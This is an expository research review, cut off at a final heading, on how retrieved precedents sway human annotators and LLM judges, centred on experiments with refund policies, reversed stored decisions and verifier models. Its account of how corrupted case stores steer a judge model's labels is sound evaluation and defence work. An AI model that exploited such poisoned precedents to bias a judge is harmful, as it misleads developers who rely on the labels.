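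Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, thought the rule itself might have caused the effect. It had the form "an animal belongs if it has three of these five features", so people following it were already judging whether each animal was similar enough to an ideal one. The rule was also fairly complicated, so they might have fallen back on memory when they found it difficult.

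Hahn and colleagues therefore used geometric shapes and stricter rules. One group of students looked for a single feature, an upside-down triangle at the side. A second group had to find three features: that triangle, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Both groups first studied 12 examples that fitted their rule. They then classified 96 new shapes, some of which closely resembled the examples in features the rule didn't mention, while others resembled them only loosely.

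With the one-feature rule, similarity made no significant difference to errors. Students wrongly rejected 26 shapes that closely resembled the examples and 33 that did not. With the three-feature rule, the numbers were 46 and 61, or about 4.6% and 6.1% of the decisions, a significant difference. Students also recognised shapes that closely resembled the examples faster, by 110 milliseconds in the first block of trials and 37 in the last.

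*Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010) later reported four experiments in which the rules were always sufficient and attention to similarity could only do harm. Similarity still affected both errors and response times, even with a one-feature rule, and the researchers concluded that people can't switch the effect off. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) compared some of these results with a computer model that chooses between applying the rule and recalling an example. When the model received feedback on its answers, it learned to rely on the rule and the similarity effect shrank, but people who received the same feedback still showed a robust effect.

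These effects are real but small. Error rates in the 2010 experiments were between 5% and 9%, so people followed the rule most of the time, and many of the differences were fractions of a second. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) also found that, in some conditions, the same person used both rules and examples. If an annotator has a clear principle, a misleading precedent would probably change a few labels in a hundred at most.

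The effect might be even smaller with text. Allen found none when he presented the animals as written lists of features. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2006) describes an experiment by Regehr and Brooks in which the effect disappeared when the features did not form a distinctive whole. A user's request and a model's response are more memorable than a bare list of features, so it is hard to say whether the effect would appear with them.

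But Allen found that memories of earlier items helped people when the rule didn't predict the category perfectly. The camera principle is also incomplete, so an annotator could reasonably consult the child case, but consulting past cases might draw attention to the flatmate's kitchen too.

### Judges and a single precedent

Two experiments suggest that professional judges, despite their training in the use of precedents, don't respond to them more strongly than students or crowd workers do. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a fairly weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage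 points between the two defendants.

The judges' written reasons, however, discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's personal characteristics. A developer who asks annotators to explain their labels should expect the same problem, because an explanation can cite a precedent that didn't affect the label.

In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues tested a stronger precedent in a similar case with 299 judges from seven countries. The precedent's effect was barely detectable, and they estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics and of an arbitrary sentence length mentioned in the materials.

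These results don't contradict Bavli and Mozer's. The mock jurors read a paragraph, then saw up to five numbers, and had no other guide to the amount. The judges had a full case file and one precedent, and they could find legal grounds to distinguish the precedent from their own case. A retrieved case may therefore have little effect on a human annotator who has plenty of other material and a firm opinion.

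### Letting people revise their own past labels

In all these experiments, someone else fixed the past decisions in advance. Annotators also build up decisions of their own, and a tool can help them keep those consistent. Kulesza and colleagues, who described how a person's concept changes during labelling, designed *structured labelling* for this purpose. People sort items into groups within each label and can name the groups. If they change their mind about a group, they can revise the whole group instead of finding each item separately. In a controlled study, people labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling.

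An annotator working on the camera principle might create a group called "told, but no longer aware" and put the father's case in it under "complies". Ten cases later, she might read about a man who was told about a camera while under anaesthetic, and decide that being told isn't enough. She could then move the whole group, including the father's case, to "violates". If a system had retrieved the father's case as a fixed precedent, she would have been more likely to repeat the earlier label.

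Revising her earlier labels makes them agree with an annotator's latest reading of "told". That reading may still be wrong, and another annotator might group the same cases differently. If the two compared their groups, they could see that they disagreed about what "told" means, which they could not learn from the labels alone.

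## Whether a model follows the decisions or the facts of past cases

The mock jurors in Bavli and Mozer's experiment saw what earlier juries had awarded but not the facts behind the awards. A precedent in AI feedback usually includes its facts, and these normally support the recorded decision, since most approved requests deserved approval. If an AI judge sees such a precedent and approves a similar request, we can't tell whether it followed the facts or the decision.

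Yao and colleagues separated the effect of past cases' facts from the effect of the recorded decisions by changing each independently in their refund experiment (*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, preprint, November 2026).

### Changing one part of a precedent at a time

The main experiment uses paraphrases of nine public policies, including Best Buy's return policy, an Allianz travel insurance policy and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. The 65 borderline requests are short fact sheets written for these policies. The precedents are close variants of each request, with a few details changed so that the policy clearly calls for either approval or denial. Human annotators checked 20 precedents and agreed with the intended decision on all 20.

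One of the policies comes from Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. Valve refunds a game if the buyer asks within 14 days and has played for less than two hours. It also offers to look at requests outside these limits, which leaves room for judgement. Suppose a player has played a game for 40 minutes and asks for a refund 16 days after buying it because it keeps crashing. The same request made on day 10 could be a close variant that should be approved. In one of the study's actual Steam variants, the request should be denied because the buyer wants a refund for in-game currency in a game Valve didn't make.

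The model would receive the player's request in seven versions of the prompt:

- three precedents with facts that call for approval, all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or all without a decision
- three precedents with facts that call for denial, again marked APPROVE, marked DENY or without a decision
- no precedents

The policy and the player's request are the same in all seven, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from the precedents. The researchers ran each version six times for each of the 65 requests, which makes 390 decisions per version. These are the approval rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

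| Recorded decisions | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the time.

### Calculating the two effects

Let y(*q*, *d*) be 1 if the model approves the request and 0 if it denies it, where *q* is the outcome that the precedents' facts support and *d* is the decision recorded with them. The recorded-decision effect, L, compares APPROVE with DENY while the facts stay the same, and averages the result over the two kinds of facts:

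L = ½ [y(approve, APPROVE) − y(approve, DENY)] + ½ [y(deny, APPROVE) − y(deny, DENY)]

The facts contrast, F, compares the two kinds of facts when the precedents have no recorded decisions:

F = y(approve, none) − y(deny, none)

Averaged over all requests and runs, the values of y become the approval rates in the table:

L = ½ (44.1 − 5.6) + ½ (73.6 − 28.7) = ½ (38.5 + 44.9) = 41.7 points

F = 33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 points

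(The paper gives −26.2, because the rates in the table are rounded.)

DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the recorded ones (L is positive) and away from the outcome that the precedents' facts supported (F is negative). The player would be less likely to get his money back if his request came after three similar requests made on day 10, with no decisions attached, than if it came after three hopeless ones.

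Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also measured the recorded-decision effect on 34 requests under six fictional policies, this time including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and policies | Recorded-decision effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, public | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) |
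| GPT-5.6 Luna, public | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fictional | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fictional | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, fictional | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) | |

The directions of these effects are well established for these models. The recorded-decision effect was positive under each of the nine public policies for both DeepSeek and Luna, and DeepSeek's facts contrast was negative under all nine. If either direction were equally likely for each policy, all nine would match with a probability of 1 in 256. The sizes are less certain. Luna's recorded-decision effect ranged from 8 to 52 points across policies. DeepSeek's larger effect under the fictional policies may be partly due to its role in making the materials. It drafted most of the candidate requests and all of their close variants, and the researchers kept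 only variants that it had decided the intended way twice.

Where the precedents appeared in the prompt made little difference. In a separate run with the fictional policies, the recorded-decision effect was 43.4 points when the precedents came in a user's message, 46.3 when they came in the model's own earlier reply and 40.8 when a lookup tool returned them. The researchers detected no difference between the three.

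### Larger models

The preprint's abstract covers three Claude and three GPT models and reports a slightly smaller recorded-decision effect for DeepSeek (39.1 points). Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the two largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol moved away from the recorded decisions with one set of variants. But the facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, by 13 to 41 points.

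This suggests that a case store may not keep labels steady when the judge model changes. If a developer replaces Haiku with Opus but keeps the same principle text, case store and search, some borderline cases could get new labels because Haiku's labels depended partly on the recorded decisions and Opus's may not. Nobody has tested such a switch directly, but the results give no reason to assume that two versions of a model will use the same precedents in the same way.

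### How the effects combine in an ordinary case store

When the stored decisions are correct, precedents whose facts call for approval are marked APPROVE and those whose facts call for denial are marked DENY. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after the first kind and 28.7% after the second. This 15.4-point difference is the net result of two much larger effects that partly cancel out, so a developer who made only this comparison might wrongly conclude that precedents have a modest influence in the expected direction.

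Both rates are also well below the 55.1% that DeepSeek approved without precedents, so correctly decided precedents of either kind made it stricter. If a developer added such precedents, the model would approve fewer of the same borderline requests under the same policy, so a method meant to reduce label drift would cause it. The size of the drop would depend on the mix of precedents. The experiment always showed three with the same outcome, whereas a real search would often return precedents with different outcomes.

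Denials moved DeepSeek more than approvals did, which partly explains the strictness. Adding DENY decisions to the same precedents lowered the approval rate by 27.5 points when the facts called for approval and by 30.5 when they called for denial. Adding APPROVE decisions raised it by only 11.0 and 14.4 points. The paper doesn't give confidence intervals for these comparisons.

The same four numbers are some evidence of whether DeepSeek was interpreting the precedents or copying them. A lawyer would give some decisions more weight than others. If Valve refused a refund to someone who asked on day 10, it should also refuse the player who asked on day 16, because his request is weaker. But if Valve refused someone with a hopeless request, a lawyer couldn't conclude much about the player's case. A model that reasoned like this would react to DENY mainly when the precedents' facts called for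 approval, and to APPROVE mainly when they called for denial. DeepSeek reacted to each decision about equally whether the facts called for approval or denial, so it seems to have followed the decisions without much regard for whether the facts made them informative.

That doesn't quite prove copying, because three denials in a row might suggest that a company is strict in general, which would be a reason to deny the next request whatever the facts of the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues also never changed the policy text, so their results can't show whether the precedents made DeepSeek follow it more or less closely.

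The paper measures how often DeepSeek approved requests, not how often it gave the same answer when a request was repeated, so it doesn't report whether precedents made the model more consistent. But the approval rates do set a minimum for consistency. If the average approval rate is *p*, two tries at the same request will match at least p² + (1 − p)² of the time on average. This minimum is 51% without precedents, 51% with correct approvals and 59% with correct denials. The true figures could be much higher, because DeepSeek might have always approved some requests and always denied others. The clearest case of consistency in the experiment, with a minimum of 89%, came from precedents that deserved approval but were wrongly marked DENY.

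### Close variants and other cases

The precedents so far were near-copies of the request. To see whether this mattered, Yao and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the close variants of another borderline request, chosen at random from those under the same policy. For example, the precedents for the player with the crashing game could be variants of a request about an unwanted gift.

| Precedents | Recorded-decision effect | Facts contrast |
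|---|---|---|
| The request's own close variants | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) |
| Another request's close variants | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |
| Difference | +33.7 (21.9 to 45.7) | −6.7 (−22.5 to 8.6) |

When the precedents came from another request, the recorded-decision effect fell by about four fifths, while most of the facts contrast remained. The remaining 9-point recorded-decision effect missed the standard the researchers had set in advance, because its interval reached zero. A small effect probably still exists, since a second run with the same kind of precedents gave 11.5 points (2.2 to 20.9).

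Under the fictional policies, the researchers tried a third kind of precedent, clear cases of the same policy that DeepSeek had drafted separately. These gave a recorded-decision effect of 15.4 to 22.8 points, depending on how the prompt delivered them, and a facts contrast of about −30. Again, the model followed the decisions less when the cases weren't near-copies, but the effect of the facts was just as large.

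Earlier research found a similar effect for recorded answers. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) included an exact copy of the test sentence with the wrong label among the examples in the prompt, and the model GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time. Yao and colleagues can't attribute their result to similarity alone, because variants of a different request also involve different facts and sometimes different rules.

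When the precedents are variants of another request, the facts may outweigh the decisions. The difference in approval rate after correct approvals and after correct denials equals the effect of the recorded decisions plus the average effect of the facts when decisions are present. By this calculation from the paper's averages, DeepSeek approved about 17 points more often after correct approvals than after correct denials when the precedents were variants of the same request, but about 7 points less often when they were variants of another request.

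The second figure has no confidence interval and could be noise, but one other result points the same way. In one run, DeepSeek decided three easy requests, all correctly, before it reached the borderline one in the same conversation. It then approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −26.8 to 5.4).

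If this pattern is real, a developer can't assume that a precedent recorded as "complies" makes a judge more likely to answer "complies". It may do so when the new case is nearly identical to the precedent, but make that answer less likely when the two cases are only loosely similar.

### Why approvable precedents lead to denials

Most of the facts contrast comes from precedents that deserve approval. Yao and colleagues compared each kind of precedent with a lookup that returned no past cases, so the presence of a search in the prompt couldn't explain the result. When the precedents had no recorded decisions, showing the model approvable variants of the same request lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points (interval 12.9 to 32.2). Deniable variants raised it by 6.7 points, but the interval included zero.

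Confusion between a precedent's facts and the request's doesn't explain this. In just 48 of 2,340 decisions, DeepSeek gave a justification that used a fact found only in a precedent, and leaving those decisions out didn't change the conclusions. If DeepSeek had confused the facts, approvable facts in a precedent should also have led to *more* approvals.

The approvable precedents lowered DeepSeek's approval rate about as much for requests that people would approve as for requests they would deny. The human annotators had agreed on a decision for 39 of the borderline requests. The facts contrast was −24.6 points on the 19 they would approve and −23.3 on the 20 they would deny. If the precedents had corrected mistakes, perhaps by helping DeepSeek notice that a request lacked something the policy demanded, they should have lowered the approval rate mainly for requests that deserved denial.

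With so few requests, the difference between the two groups could be about 25 points in either direction. The comparison therefore shows that the push does some harm, but it doesn't rule out some correction as well.

Yao and colleagues consider two explanations for the push. In the first, which they call discriminative inference, the model works out what the request lacks by comparing it with the precedents. The day-10 requests have one thing that the player's doesn't, a date within the limit, so the model treats the missing fact as decisive. In the second, which they call a contrast bias, the precedents raise the standard the model applies, so an average request looks poor next to three excellent ones, whatever it lacks.

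Suppose an AI judge sees the invented child case, without its decision, before it labels the case of the father with dementia. Both were told about the tracking, but the child still knows about it and the father has forgotten. A judge that compares the two might conclude that "knowledge" means being aware now, and decide that the father's daughter should not get an answer. Other judges that saw the same precedent might read the word the same way, whether or not that reading is right. If the child case only makes the judge stricter, the judge has learned nothing about "knowledge", and a clearly acceptable request about something else would have affected the label as much.

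Requests for in-game items from Valve's own games could test the explanations, because Valve refunds those items under a separate rule, within 48 hours if the buyer hasn't used them. Three approvable requests of this kind wouldn't show what the player's request lacks under the 14-day rule. If they still made a refund less likely, the model must be applying a stricter standard. If they had no effect, it was probably responding to what the request lacked.

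The experiment with another request's precedents only approximates this test, because in 52 of the 65 pairs every approvable precedent relied on a rule that one of the request's own approvable variants also used. Those precedents could still reveal something missing. Only four pairs had no such overlap, far too few to analyse. The facts contrast was −20.8 points in the 52 pairs with full overlap and −28.2 in the other 13, where the interval ran from −50.0 to 9.3.

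Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, found a similar pattern in a different task, with models that are now old. They asked language models to score several passages at a time for relevance to a search query. In each comparison, the later passages were the same moderately relevant ones, while the first four or eight were either highly relevant or irrelevant. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave the later passages lower scores when the first ones were highly relevant. The larger Llama 2 model did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it gave them slightly higher scores.

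This looks like a stricter standard, and Chen and colleagues compare it to a bias earlier research found in people who judge search results. But a moderately relevant passage also lacks something that a highly relevant one has, so the result could also reflect that difference.

### Cases that the model finds easy

All 65 requests were borderline for DeepSeek, so the effects might be smaller on requests that it decides the same way every time. Yao and colleagues tested this on 72 more requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied in earlier tries. The recorded-decision effect on these was 4.0 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504), compared with 11.5 points on the borderline requests in the same run.

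When all the cases are grouped by how DeepSeek decided them without precedents in this run, the effect was −0.3 points on cases it always denied, 9.8 on cases it always approved and 13.1 on the rest. The estimate for always-approved cases is uncertain (−0.5 to 22.1), but precedents may affect decisions even on those cases.

These precedents were variants of another request, a kind that has little effect even on borderline requests, so the experiment can't show how easy cases respond to near-copies of themselves. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna are more worrying on this point. The researchers had chosen the requests because they were difficult for DeepSeek, but Luna decided 45 of the 65 the same way in all six tries without precedents. On those 45, the request's own close variants still produced a recorded-decision effect of 27.2 points (17.4 to 37.0), compared with 45.0 points on the other 20.

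Six identical answers don't prove Luna would always give the same answer, but its decisions on most of these requests were fairly stable before it saw any precedents. Near-copies with the right decisions might have kept them stable, whereas ones with different decisions would have introduced disagreement.

Some cases have an answer that a computer can check. Yao and colleagues wrote 24 requests that depend on one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days between two dates to see whether they exceed a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% right alone, 93.8% with three correctly decided precedents and 81.2% when the same precedents carried the wrong decisions. Correct precedents may help even when the rule settles the answer, but the difference between correct and wrong decisions was uncertain (−1.5 to 31.9 points), and the researchers treat the result as inconclusive. Oddly, precedents with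 wrong decisions did no visible harm compared with having no precedents. Perhaps they helped DeepSeek focus on the right dates, which made up for the wrong decisions.

### When the model thinks first

DeepSeek normally answered without reasoning first. With its thinking mode on, the recorded-decision effect under the fictional policies fell from 55.1 points to 37.5. The drop was statistically significant, although each setting had only two runs per request.

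Turning on thinking also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate without precedents, from 54.4% to 25.0%. This left DENY precedents less room to lower the rate, which may explain some of the model's apparent resistance to recorded decisions. The approval rate fell even though the written policies stayed the same, so a developer who turned on thinking to protect the judge from bad precedents could cause more label drift than the precedents did.

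According to the abstract, telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions also reduced their effect without removing it.

### When the search returns near-copies

A search that ranks cases by similarity tends to find the precedents whose recorded decisions have the most influence. In another of Yao and colleagues' experiments, a keyword search filled 96 of 102 places with a close variant of the new request. This shows that the search finds close variants when they exist, but not how common they would be elsewhere, because Yao and colleagues had stocked the case store with them.

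AI feedback would probably produce many near-identical cases. A model in training often writes several responses to the same request, so a store of past cases could hold dozens that differ only in a sentence or two. People also send chatbots the same popular prompts with small changes.

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) reports a test of a tool that helps British judges draft their judgments. The tool searched about 4,000 past judgments for passages similar to a draft, and the researchers and a legal expert graded the results by how useful they were as legal analogies. Passages with the highest similarity scores often repeated the draft almost word for word and got low grades. A judge who sees a list of such passages might think many courts agree when there is really only one example. The paper recommends that tools detect near-verbatim matches and tell the user about them.

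A close variant is a good precedent if it differs from the new case only in details that don't affect the decision. If two requests differ only in the name of the game, a developer wants the model to follow the earlier decision. But the variants in Yao and colleagues' experiment differed in the details that decided the outcome, as the flatmate's case differs from the father's, and a similarity score doesn't weight those details more heavily than others.

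Hiding the recorded decisions removes the effect that depends most on near-copies, but the facts of the past cases still shift the label in every model the researchers tested for this. Replacing near-copies with looser matches has the same drawback.

Training might make a model less likely to copy past decisions blindly. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with different kinds of examples in their prompts. In a stress test, models trained with similar examples copied answers more blindly than models trained with contrasting ones. The test used shuffled examples that would not occur in deployment, so it is still a guess that such training would help a judge with retrieved precedents.

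We can also only guess how large the effects would be in AI feedback. One of the researchers wrote the public-policy requests to be close calls, and the experiment used the ones on which DeepSeek was undecided. Real cases are longer than a fact sheet, and a constitution is usually vaguer than a refund policy, which might make a judge depend more on precedents. The researchers compared variants of the same request with variants of another request only in DeepSeek. They also fixed the precedents in advance, whereas a working case store keeps receiving new cases. The search might return near-copies for one case in a hundred or for most cases.

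## What happens when the stored decisions are wrong

A case store can contain wrong decisions because an annotator made a careless mistake, or because whoever decided the cases misread the principle. The harm depends partly on how the errors are distributed across the store, and it may grow if the judge's new labels later become precedents.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong decisions using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a store of 468 precedents under six fictional policies. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search picked the three most similar precedents, which DeepSeek saw before deciding the request. They then reversed up to half of the recorded decisions at random. In other runs, they reversed 10% or 25%, choosing the precedents that the search ranked highest. The search compared only facts, so reversing decisions did not change which three precedents DeepSeek saw for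 each request.

The *deviation* is how far DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the store's errors, compared with its decisions when the store was clean. With 25% of the store reversed at random, the deviation was 18.3 points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.4). With 25% reversed among the top-ranked precedents, it was 40.2 points (30.3 to 50.7).

In each run, a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, but the search showed the judge more of them in the second. The 117 top-ranked precedents all had wrong decisions in that run, and the search had retrieved each of them for at least one request. It filled 234 places in total (it also served 44 easier requests), so at least half of the precedents shown had a wrong decision. A random sample of the store would not reveal this difference between the runs, but a developer could find it by checking the precedents that the search returns.

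Reversing only 10% of the store, again among the top-ranked precedents, gave an even larger deviation of 53.3 points. The deviation was smaller at 25% because a wrong APPROVE and a wrong DENY more often appeared together and cancelled out, and the measure counts such requests as zero. The difference therefore doesn't mean that fewer errors do more harm.

### Checking each precedent before the judge sees it

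As a remedy, Yao and colleagues added a *verifier*, a model that decides each retrieved precedent again from its facts and the policy. Its decision replaces the stored one. The verifier never sees the stored decision, which is a sensible precaution because a model may confirm a label it is shown. *Adjudicator* (2025), which describes a system for correcting wrong labels, reports that this tendency was the main difficulty. GPT-4.1 also showed it in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

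The researchers tried DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 as verifiers. In the full version, the verifier judged each precedent in a separate call. In the cheaper, selective version, it judged all three precedents in one call, then rechecked any with an uncertain verdict or a high search score.

| What DeepSeek saw | Deviation, 25% reversed at random | Deviation, 25% reversed among top-ranked | Accuracy on 44 easier requests (25% reversed at random) |
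|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | +18.3 | +40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored decisions and an instruction to re-derive them | +10.8 | +39.2 | 97.0% |
| Facts without decisions | +2.9 | +16.7 | 96.2% |
| Verifier's decisions (range over four versions) | −2.0 to +5.9 | +4.9 to +9.8 | 94.7% to 97.0% |
| No precedents | +7.8 | +18.6 | 89.4% |

By this measure, the verifiers removed most of the deviation. Telling DeepSeek to work out each past decision for itself hardly helped when the errors were among the top-ranked precedents. Asking DeepSeek four times and taking the majority answer didn't help at all (17.6 and 43.1 points), because all four prompts contained the same wrong decisions.

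The last row of the table shows a deviation even though a judge without precedents can't be affected by errors in the store. The deviation is measured against results with a clean store, where correct decisions also influence DeepSeek. If the correct decisions are DENY, they lower its approval rate. Without them the rate rises, as it would with wrong APPROVE decisions. The 16.7 points for facts without decisions have the same kind of cause, because hiding the decisions removes the correct ones along with the wrong ones.

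### The missed target and the verifier's own mistakes

Before the experiment, Yao and colleagues set a target that the verifiers should remove at least 70% of the shift caused by random errors in a quarter of the store. All four verifiers missed it. On the planned score, the shift was 15.7 points with the stored decisions and 7.8 to 10.8 points with the verifiers, a reduction of 31% to 50%. The confidence interval for each reduction included zero.

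The planned score and the deviation treat the verifier's own mistakes differently. Suppose the three camera cases are retrieved as precedents for the case of the father with dementia. The right decisions are "violates" for the flatmate and laptop cases and "complies" for the child case, but the store has "complies" for the laptop case. The verifier corrects the laptop case but wrongly changes the child case to "violates". The judge then receives three "violates" precedents and labels the father's case "violates", although it would have chosen "complies" if given the right decisions.

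This change counts as +1 in the planned score, because the label moved in the direction of the mistake the judge saw. It counts as −1 in the deviation, because the store's error was toward "complies" and the label moved the other way. Over many requests, the verifier's mistakes can partly cancel out in the deviation, but they add up in the planned score.

The deviation is a reasonable measure of how much of the store's error still reaches the label. The planned score also includes the new errors that checking introduces, and a developer has to deal with both kinds. The researchers added the deviation as an extra analysis, which is another reason not to give it more weight than the missed target.

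The verifier's mistakes also do some harm when the store has no errors. On the clean store, between 21.6% and 30.4% of DeepSeek's decisions with a verifier differed from its decisions with the stored precedents alone. When the researchers repeated the run without a verifier, 14.7% differed. The increase over this repeat run was statistically clear for only one of the four verifiers, but a developer who adds a verifier to a good case store may change labels without improving them.

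The experiment also gave DeepSeek an advantage as a verifier. The store included 288 precedents that DeepSeek had already decided the intended way twice, and the other 180 had an answer that a computer could work out from one rule. Precedents in AI feedback would often be less clear, so a verifier could erase the reading they were supposed to pass on, as well as catch slips. Suppose the people responsible for the camera principle decided that one line in a staff handbook does not give staff "knowledge". A verifier that applies the word more loosely would treat their ruling as an error and overwrite it. The next model version might apply the word differently again, and the judge would then receive the same cases with new decisions.

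### Scattered and shared errors

A toy model shows why the spread of the errors matters. The numbers are invented. A judge sees three precedents that should all have the same decision as the new case. Half the time it copies the decision that most of them have. The other half it decides for itself and is wrong 10% of the time. A quarter of the decisions in the store are wrong. If *m* is the probability that most of the precedents shown are wrong, then

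probability of a wrong label = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × 0.10

If the errors are scattered, each precedent is wrong independently of the others. Most of the three are wrong if exactly two are or if all three are:

*m* = 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

The judge then gives a wrong label 12.8% of the time. If the errors are shared, the three precedents are either all right or all wrong, so *m* is 0.25 and the judge is wrong 17.5% of the time. Showing more precedents reduces only the scattered errors:

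| Precedents shown | Wrong labels, scattered errors | Wrong labels, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 7 | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 17.5% |

With three precedents, the judge makes more errors than the 10% it would make alone, even if the errors in the store are scattered. The precedents would help if less than about 20% of the store were wrong with scattered errors, or less than 10% with shared ones. On borderline cases, where the judge alone might be wrong 40% of the time, three precedents from the same store reduce its error rate to 27.8% with scattered errors and 32.5% with shared ones.

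Annotators' slips are probably scattered across the stored cases, but a misreading of the principle can cause the same error in many similar cases. If the person who decided the laptop case thought any mention of monitoring in a handbook was enough, similar cases about work phones and office cameras would be wrong in the same way. A search for similar cases would return all three together, so the judge would see three precedents that agree and no sign that they were wrong.

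A training experiment found a difference in the same direction. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a model on labels from a language model after making some of them wrong. Scattered errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while the same share of errors between easily confused categories lowered it by 7.4 points. Most settings were run only once, and a model that trains on thousands of labels may respond differently to errors than a judge that reads three.

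The toy judge copies precedents blindly, so the toy model overestimates errors in cases that the rules settle. On the 44 easier requests in Yao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek was wrong 10.6% of the time without precedents, much like the toy judge. Its error rate fell to 5.3% with three precedents from a store in which a random 25% of decisions were wrong, whereas the toy model predicts a rise. The difference is only seven decisions out of 132, but the precedents' facts may have helped DeepSeek apply the rule, as with the arithmetic requests.

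### When new labels become precedents

So far the store has stayed fixed, but in a working system, new labels could become precedents. Suppose the toy judge's unchecked labels replace the whole store at regular intervals, and the errors are shared. The store's error rate then moves toward the judge's own 10%. If 25% of the stored decisions are wrong at first, the share falls to 17.5%, then 13.8%, then 11.9%. Old errors gradually disappear because the judge copies only half the time. A store that starts with no errors gets worse, with 5% of its decisions wrong after the first replacement, then 7.5%, then 8.8%.

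Yao and colleagues write that researchers still have to study a continuing stream of requests. The nearest evidence comes from *agents*, systems in which a language model completes tasks and saves records of them to use in later tasks. These tasks differ from labelling in that a record usually contains a worked solution, and there is often a known answer to compare it with.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding what to store, using three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one named the type of attack in network traffic. Each began with 100 or 180 example records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four past records for each task. All three used GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments.

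| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. For the driving agent, the researchers confirmed that errors in memory were a cause. They let it retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its own stored solutions with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the gap between using correct solutions and using its own widened as it worked through more tasks.

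Xiong and colleagues also found that an agent's output resembled the retrieved output more closely when the two tasks were similar. By itself this is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar solutions anyway. But it fits Yao and colleagues' finding that recorded decisions had a larger effect with near-copies.

The network agent is the most like a judge, since it chooses one of 34 categories, and storing everything harmed its results least. It got only three more tasks wrong out of 1,200 than when it stored nothing new. Errors in stored labels may therefore do less damage than errors in stored solutions, although one agent is weak evidence.

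### Stored cases and stored conclusions

An agent can also store lessons drawn from its records. A judge, for example, might store "telling someone counts as knowledge" instead of the child case itself. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents should keep such lessons. They used three open-weight models and three sets of text-based tasks: household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Over ten rounds, the agents updated their memories on training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks.

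On average, agents that stored only raw records succeeded on 53.5% of the test tasks, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. The researchers' method did best, at 59.9%. It keeps the raw records, draws a lesson from them when a task needs one, and discards the lesson afterwards.

The researchers let agents use new lessons for the current task and then either discard or keep them. Discarding them worked better in all four settings. On household chores, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the lessons and 26.7% when it kept them. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

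Correct lessons did help in another of the researchers' tests. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 app-based tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without a lesson, 40% with the correct lessons and 20% with the incorrect ones. Incorrect lessons lowered the total by only about one task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that correct lessons help than that incorrect ones harm.

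Longer use may make the harm more visible. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 programming tasks with two existing memory methods. Both methods helped at first, but later the model did worse with either one than with no memory, on the first 50 tasks as well as on 50 new ones. The toy model can't produce this result, because in it, storing the judge's own labels never makes the judge worse than it would be alone. The researchers suggest that misleading lessons kept being reused and that new entries crowded out useful older ones. This crowding out could also happen in a growing case store, even if every decision in it were right.

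### Cleaning up the store

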